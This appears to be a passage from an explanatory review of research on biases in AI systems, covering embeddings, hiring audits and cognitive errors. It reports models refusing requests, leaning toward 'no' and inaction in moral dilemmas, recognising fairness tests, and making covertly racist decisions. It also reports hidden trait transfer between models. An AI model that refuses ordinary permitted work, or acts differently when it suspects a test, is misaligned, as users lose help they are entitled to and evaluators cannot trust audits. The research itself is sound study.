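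It is also unclear what in the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would predict different continuations. Hiding those places from the student mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites other experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. Yet when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models, but only 5–36% in a second family.

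*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same. Besides numbers, traits can also pass through the scores that one model gives another's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this only for some combinations of student, task and trait.

Most of these experiments involve fondness for animals, and a prejudice about borrowers may not transfer as easily. But they do show that reading the training examples isn't always enough to find what a network will inherit from them. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with nearly the same measured preference could pass on quite different amounts of it, depending on how their own training documents had expressed it, so they recommend examining the teacher's training data as well. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*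 instead identified acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without looking at the data.

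## Which human prejudices have been measured in trained systems?

Language programs picked up human prejudices well before chatbots existed. Many older programs represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. Nobody told the program what any word meant. Instead, training adjusted the numbers until words that appeared in similar contexts had similar lists. In the Princeton CITP blog post *Language necessarily contains human biases*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings lie close together.

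Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested whether distances in this space match prejudices psychologists had already measured in people. They used GloVe, a standard embedding trained on about 840 billion words of web text. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2017.

### Flowers, insects and names

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's associations. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the experimenter swaps the pairings. Most people sort faster in the first round, and the difference in speed shows how strongly they associate flowers with pleasant things.

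Caliskan and colleagues' word-embedding association test measures how close words are in the embedding space, instead of measuring people's reaction times. It takes four lists of words, which *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2019) reprints: 25 flowers (such as "tulip"), 25 insects ("maggot"), 25 pleasant words ("sunrise") and 25 unpleasant ones ("filth").

The test measures the closeness of two words by their cosine similarity, written cos, which is 1 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each flower or insect w, it computes

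association(w) = average of cos(w, a) over the pleasant words a − average of cos(w, b) over the unpleasant words b

It then compares the flowers with the insects:

d = (average association of the flowers − average association of the insects) / standard deviation of the association over all 50 words

Suppose there were only four words, with associations of 0.20 for "rose", 0.10 for "tulip", −0.05 for "wasp" and −0.15 for "flea". The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.10, a gap of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.135, so the effect size d is about 1.86. With two lists of equal length, d can't exceed 2.

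To check that a gap isn't luck, the test divides the same 50 words into two lists at random and measures how often random lists differ by as much as the real ones. For flowers and insects, the chance of this was below one in ten million. Researchers can also use the test with other lists. For example, *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used it with male and female words in Dutch, changing the lists where a word had no good translation.

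Caliskan and colleagues set their results beside those of the human experiments:

| Words compared | Associated with | d in people | d in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
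| Male and female names | career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The two columns agree in direction, but their sizes aren't comparable. The human figure depends on how much people differ from one another, while the embedding figure depends on how much words differ. The embedding's 1.81 and the human 0.72 therefore don't show that the embedding is more than twice as sexist as the public.

Part of knowing English is knowing that people like flowers better than maggots, and the embedding learned this harmless association by the same process as its preference among names. Some of its associations are also accurate. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how close an occupation's name was to female words in the embedding and the share of American workers in that occupation who were women. The calculation does not distinguish prejudices from facts or harmless tastes, so somebody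 has to decide which associations are unwelcome.

Narayanan's blog post concluded that AI trained on language will "inevitably imbibe" human biases. The draft paper's title included the word "necessarily", but the published title does not.

### Accurate records, wrong label

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that, unlike an embedding, was used to make decisions about people. American hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nurses and appointments for people with complicated illnesses. The program gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration.

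The team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Among patients with the same score, the black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for the white patients.

The program's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, because sicker people generally need more care, which costs more. But care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because black patients had worse access to it. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

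The bills here were correct, unlike the labels in the earlier loan example, where staff had recorded good payers as defaulters. The mistake was to treat a bill as a measure of illness. Poor access to care would produce the same pattern in the costs even if no prejudiced doctor had entered anything in the file.

Changing the label greatly reduced the bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the same data, black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a program that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%. This is the clearest case of researchers tracing a bias in a working system to its source and mostly removing it. They could do this because they had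 a separate record of how ill the patients were, the kind of outside information that a lender with suspicious files lacks.

### Prejudice without any mention of race

Developers train chatbots not to insult racial groups. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for prejudice without mentioning race. They adapted an old experiment in which listeners hear the same thing said in two dialects and judge the speakers.

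The researchers gave the models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They counted an adjective as a stereotype about speakers of African American English if it was more probable after texts in that dialect. They used 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, and another 2,000 tweets in each dialect that did not match in meaning. The models were twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

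"Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English. They were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 study. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group, but all negative when only dialect indicated it.

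Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for the standard dialect. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for the standard dialect. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they are little evidence of the size of the effect in real use, since real courts don't decide cases on a single tweet.

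Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against unusual English could not account for the results.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on people's ratings of answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the stereotypes about openly named African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the stereotypes drawn from dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that developers know about open racism and remove it, while the usual collections of rated answers contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. If they are right, post-training may miss prejudices that developers haven't thought to look for.

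### Models that pass the explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split even when the prompt names the groups. They first gave GPT-4 the standard tests. On questions without enough information to single out a person, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. On 70 yes/no decisions, it treated groups nearly alike.

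Their own test borrows from the same psychological experiment as the embedding test but needs only the model's answers. This is useful because companies keep the insides of many models secret. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. With words about weddings and offices, the score is

bias = (Julia's share of wedding words among all words given to Julia) + (Ben's share of office words among all words given to Ben) − 1

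A score of 1 means every word was paired in line with the stereotype, −1 means every word was paired against it, and 0 means no association. Given sixteen words to pair with "black" or "white", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. When the choice was "girl" or "boy" for fourteen school subjects, one answer put five of the seven humanities with "girl" and five of the seven sciences with "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

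Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models, from small open ones to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. The models showed a positive bias toward gay people, so not every association disfavored the less powerful group.

To test decisions as well as word associations, the team also asked the models to divide tasks between two people. In one prompt, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to suggest the executive job for a white candidate and the secretarial job for a black one. When the researchers put both tests in one prompt, a one-unit rise in the association score went with 2.68 times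 the odds of a discriminatory decision.

They acknowledge that the correlation may be weaker for ordinary tasks, because they built the decisions to match the word lists. The form of the question also affects the result. Julia and Ben cannot both lead the management workshop, so the model must choose between them and even a slight bias can decide the answer, much as the lender's cut-off turned a modest gap in scores into a large gap in approvals. When the team described one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4's answers were less biased, though still not perfectly even.

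### Résumés with the names changed

Economists study discrimination by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and employers have tended to favour white names. Researchers now give the same kind of pairs to language models. Because a model can read thousands of résumés under several names each, the comparison is very precise. But the results vary much more than those on word associations.

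Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings. These instructions worked in a bare setting, where the interview rates for black and white names differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

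The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With Meta's description, the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of black candidates, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

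Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, and the gaps stayed about the same size. This suggests that those phrases don't explain the direction of the gaps.

Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Searches by keyword and by another model found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. The researchers also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the name changed, and again found none. Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that shifts decisions but isn't cited in the reasoning.

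Removing names from the résumés did not fully solve the problem either. When the résumés instead listed membership of a college's alumni network, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The college is a proxy for race, as the postcode was in the mortgage case.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal numbers. They ran a model on texts about white and black people, averaged its internal values for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that stands for race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its values along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

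new values = old values − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If texts about the two groups average 3 and 1 along this direction, the midpoint is 2, so the edit changes the model's value for a résumé from 2.8 to 2 and leaves everything unrelated to the direction unchanged. Applying this edit for gender and race at every layer brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

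The researchers found the direction using simple invented texts, yet editing it shrank the gap between colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race rather than merely responding to the colleges' academic reputations. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot use it.

### The same résumé at a lower salary

A newer audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found a gap in the older direction. It completed each of 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. In one example, the candidate was either Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", or Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

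Five models estimated a salary for every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a DeepSeek model, and small Llama and Mistral models. Each did so once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap still favoured the male versions in all 48 analyses the team tried. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. All five models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and OpenAI has already retired GPT-3.5.

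Emily and Ryan differ in job description as well as gender, and a "technical lead" may well earn more than a "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and gave some male names the female-coded descriptions and some female names the male-coded ones. They tested four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.19% for Mistral, 1.33% for Llama and 1.47% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect. In the senior role, only Llama showed a clear effect, of 1.99%.

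With the name held fixed, the male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in every case, by 1.03% to 2.85%. Where the name had a clear effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the whole gap, so only part of the gap is a response to gender itself. The rest could still harm women if people who write about them tend to choose warmer and less commanding words, but an auditor would have to show that they do so even when male and female candidates are equally good.

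Giving a model the role of the fairness-trained expert did not remove the gap. For the salary estimates, telling a model to consider only the name widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. Keita and colleagues treat this instruction as a stress test, since it may simply lead the model to use the name.

### Why the audits disagree

An audit can find a bias for or against women depending on whether it asks about hiring or pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, three questions about the same 120 résumés. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women, with an overall gap of less than three cents on the dollar. The researchers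 asked each question separately, so the lower pay can't be a trade-off for the higher chance of being hired.

This would reconcile the findings of Karvonen and Marks with those of Keita and colleagues, whose models judged different things. It doesn't account for everything, because even hiring audits have found opposite biases in the same model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that GPT-3.5 called back men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. According to Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, an earlier benchmark called JobFair found the same model biased against men in all three industries it tested. The audits used different résumés and prompts, and JobFair scored candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no.

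Gao and colleagues think racial bias varies with a model's age. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real job postings, with one black and one white name per pair. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o-mini favoured black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap.

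They suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality, and that better methods later brought some of them back. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but the "before" side of the comparison includes only one model, and JobFair's gender result for that model is in the opposite direction.

Hoffstedde and colleagues found a preference for women in Japanese-format résumés. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave five models the same résumés under male and female Japanese names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests.

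Newer models may show less of either bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of an audit can reverse its result. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, job applications, loan applications and emergency patient cases. In a previous benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side.

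Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons across the three areas, four groups and three formats was significant after correction. In hiring, black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 points. They tested what their method could detect by adding artificial gaps to the data. It reliably recovered gaps of 0.25 and 0.5 of a rank, but not gaps of 0.1 or less. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the largest the charity benchmark had reported for rankings, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medicine.

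The design of the audit affected the results about as much as the candidates' race did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a rank, which was larger than any estimated demographic effect, though the difference was not reliable. In one side experiment, black names seemed to lose 0.32 points when the researchers reworded the instructions. The researchers then found that their schedule had paired black names with weaker applications. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01, so an auditor who had stopped at the first figure would have reported a scheduling error as racial bias.

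They also found that, after ranking four copies of one application under different names, the models described the exercise as a fairness test 89% of the time without any hint. The models ranked all the copies equal, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby. Such a test therefore cannot distinguish a fair model from one that ranks any nearly identical applications equally. But test recognition doesn't explain the null result. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of different quality, the models described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and there was still no detectable racial gap.

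Vohra and Ravikiran may have found almost no bias because they kept their prompts minimal. Karvonen and Marks also found almost none until they added a company and its culture to their prompts. Either the 2026 models are more even-handed or the newer audit left out what triggers the bias. Testing the newer models with the older audit's detailed prompts would help to tell which.

### Is "inherits" the right word?

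Caliskan explained the embedding results to Princeton Alumni Weekly by saying that "humans are teaching the machines". That explanation fits those results and the stereotypes about dialect, which resemble what Americans told researchers in 1933. It is harder to apply to a model that prefers black candidates to white ones with the same résumé, because human employers have tended to do the opposite.

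If the people who rated a model's answers rewarded those that favoured women and minorities, the model would still have inherited its preference, but from the raters rather than from the history of hiring. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention such overcorrection as a proposed explanation, and Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that ratings can change how a model treats a group named in the prompt. But none of these hiring audits tested this by running the same résumés through one model before and after its post-training.

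It is also possible that nobody held the preference. Raters may never have seen a résumé. They may only have marked down insults to black people and women, and the model may have generalised this into favouring both groups. In that case, the examples would be unobjectionable and the model would not have inherited the bias from anyone.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can also form prejudices while they work, by trying out options and adapting to the results. Similarly, a human manager who has bad luck with the first two people hired from some town might never hire from there again, and so never learn that the others were fine.

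"Acquired" would be a safer word than "inherited" for the recent hiring gaps. Training can leave a network with prejudices nobody asked for, as the old argument holds, but you can't infer from history which ones. An employer who assumed the bias ran in its historical direction, and added a few points to every black applicant's score to compensate, would have widened the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured, which already favored black applicants.

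## Do language models make the same reasoning errors as people?

According to the old argument, a network will repeat people's mistakes as well as their prejudices. Psychologists have documented many of these mistakes as cognitive biases, errors of judgement that most people make in the same direction. They usually test for these biases with short written questions, which researchers can also give to a language model.

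*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known pair of questions by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you are given $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. In the second, you are given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Here most people choose the coin toss.

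Both questions offer the same choice. The certain option leaves you with $1,500 each time, and the coin leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Either answer is reasonable alone, but switching between them because one question mentions gains and the other losses is a mistake, known as a framing effect. A model that chooses the sure gain and then gambles when the question mentions losses makes the same error as people.

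Several other biases come up often in tests of models:

- Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it.
- Base-rate neglect: people overlook how rare something is. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 90 sick and 990 healthy ones test positive, so someone with a positive test has only an 8.3% chance (90/1,080) of being sick. People often guess something near 90%.
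- Belief bias: people accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, since the same reasoning would make dogs flowers.
- Conjunction fallacy: people rate "she is a bank teller and an activist" as more probable than "she is a bank teller", though everyone who fits the first description also fits the second.
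- Omission bias: people judge harm that they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm that they allow.

### Intuitive errors that grew and then vanished

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested an early language model on psychology experiments, treating it as a participant. GPT-3 handled many of the written scenarios well, but its answers depended strongly on how the researchers presented the scenarios, and it completely failed a causal reasoning task.

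*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared ten OpenAI models with 455 people. The researchers wrote 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver must say when the cave was half full. The correct answer is day 59, one doubling before the cave is full, but the tempting answer is day 30.

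| | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time, but only because they mostly failed to understand the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". As models got larger, they understood enough to give the tempting answer, and then the chat models avoided it.

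The chat models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering. This helped, but it can't fully explain their accuracy, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer. Solved examples also seem to help. With seven in the prompt, davinci-003's accuracy on puzzles like the one about the bats rose from 12% to 92%.

Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models also show "content effects", in which the subject of an argument affects their judgement of its logic. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), later work found the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

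Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, and on questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. Newer and larger models did better on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On the preference questions, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational human answer to four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences, while more data and computing power helped them with statistics, but they did not test either idea.

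### Which errors remain

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, might be expected to avoid errors that come from hasty judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of 30 management scenarios came in a neutral version and a version with something added to trigger a bias. The model chose from a numbered scale of n options, and the score was

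bias = direction × (average choice with the trigger − average choice without it) / (n − 1)

where "direction" is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an irrelevant figure moves the average choice from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10 = 0.2.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Reliable across scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
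| Anchoring | Move toward an irrelevant number | +0.163 | yes |
| Framing | Choose differently when wording stresses losses | −0.336 | yes |
| Loss aversion | Weigh a loss more than an equal gain | −0.586 | no |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | no |
| Escalation | Stick with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.070 | no |
| Availability | Overrate events that come easily to mind | −0.035 | no |

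Anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing also changed their answers, but in the opposite direction. This is still an error because the wording should make no difference.

The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. More reasoning didn't help either, though Kraishan could test only a fairly short range. Claude used about 620 tokens (pieces of words) on average at the highest setting. Asking a model to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly in all five anchoring scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, which could be chance. The small sample of five scenarios per bias limits every result in the table.

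Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When given the figures for a medical-style test in a tidy table, the models calculated the probability almost perfectly, so they did not neglect the base rate. They also showed the opposite of hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to overstate how likely an outcome had seemed once they know it happened. When Jhang disclosed the outcome and asked the models to set it aside, they gave it a slightly lower probability than before. Labelling an option as the status quo or the default had no reliable effect.

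For anchoring, Jhang used a number 1.5 times the true answer and another 1.5 times smaller, and described both as the output of a random-number generator:

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

The index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves in full proportion to it. For example, if the true answer is 600, the numbers are 900 and 400, and a model that then estimates 650 and 550 has an index of about 0.21. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of 0.95, so random numbers largely determined its estimates. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, in a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall too many of the answers for the test to measure much, since a model that can recall an answer doesn't have to estimate it. Jhang's result therefore doesn't contradict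 Kraishan's, because Kraishan's scenarios had no factual answer to recall.

Belief bias depends heavily on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on arguments where logic and common sense agree with accuracy where they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100.0% when they agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 99.7% and 91.8%. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 86.3% to 58.3%. Evidently, a model can write out its reasoning and still confuse whether a conclusion follows from the premises with whether it is true.

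### A preference for doing nothing

Researchers have found that language models exaggerate a human bias when giving moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

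The gap was large in dilemmas about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job you hate that helps many people.

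Cheung and colleagues also found that models change their answers when a yes-or-no question is reworded, an error that people hardly make. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. You could be asked whether you would leave the call to help, or whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving. On everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and shifted the models' answers toward "no" by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

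*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend wants to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he is waiting for your approval, and the model must say whether you should give it. In the second, he will go ahead unless you stop him, and the model must say whether you should. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers seem to be based on avoiding intervention rather than on what happens to the deer.

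The small open model Gemma 3 12B declined to intervene both times in 55% of dilemmas and GPT-4o-mini in 45%, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 11% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Gemini made the opposite mistake, intervening both times, in 23% of dilemmas, so a low rate of omission bias doesn't make a model consistent. Within each family, the larger model showed less omission bias.

These rates probably overstate how common the bias is. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that divided a panel of simulated philosophers, and the average rate fell from about 30% to 17% on a random selection. A model that merely tends to say "no" also gets the same score as one that prefers inaction, because "no" means inaction in both versions. Cheung and colleagues had already found that chatbots tend to say "no".

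### Errors that people don't make

Models also have weaknesses that would look odd in a person. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) altered models' moral judgements just by changing the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral views can't be upheld, because the layout of the options had affected the results.

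Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, examined the models' wrong answers and found that most did not match the human bias the question was meant to trigger. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its responses. Researchers who only counted wrong answers would have mistaken plain failures of logic or arithmetic for human biases.

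Newer models can avoid a classic reasoning error but make a related one. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never committed the conjunction fallacy in English. But about 30% of the time they broke another simple rule, that as the amount of a cause increases, the probability of its effect should keep moving in the same direction. The figures include no human comparison, so people may break this rule too.

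### Did the biases come from pretraining?

After pretraining, developers usually train a chat model further on sample requests with good answers, a form of post-training called instruction tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether a model's particular pattern of biases comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or chance.

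They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because the developers had published the data and methods for both. The models' biases also differed. On one test of belief bias, instruction tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1 like Kraishan's.

To measure the effect of chance, the team tuned each model three times on its own instruction data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Scores for 32 biases varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge exam did, and some biases that were strong under one seed nearly vanished under another. Averaged over the three seeds, the bias patterns correlated moderately with those of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

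The team then also tuned each pretrained model on the other's instruction data, a step they call cross-tuning. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They again used three seeds, which made twelve tuned models in all. The models' biases should group by instruction dataset if that data creates them, and by pretrained model if pretraining does.

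To compare the two explanations, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked which grouping of the points was tighter. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

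averaged over all the models. Two tight, distant groups score near 1, and groups that mean nothing score near 0. When the team grouped the models by pretraining, the average distance was 1.183 within groups and 1.327 between them, which gives roughly 0.11, close to the score they report.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
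| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Pretraining predicted the models' biases better than later tuning did on every measure. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups, without information about their training, grouped them by pretrained model with only two exceptions. On the belief-bias test, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive scores after the swap. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

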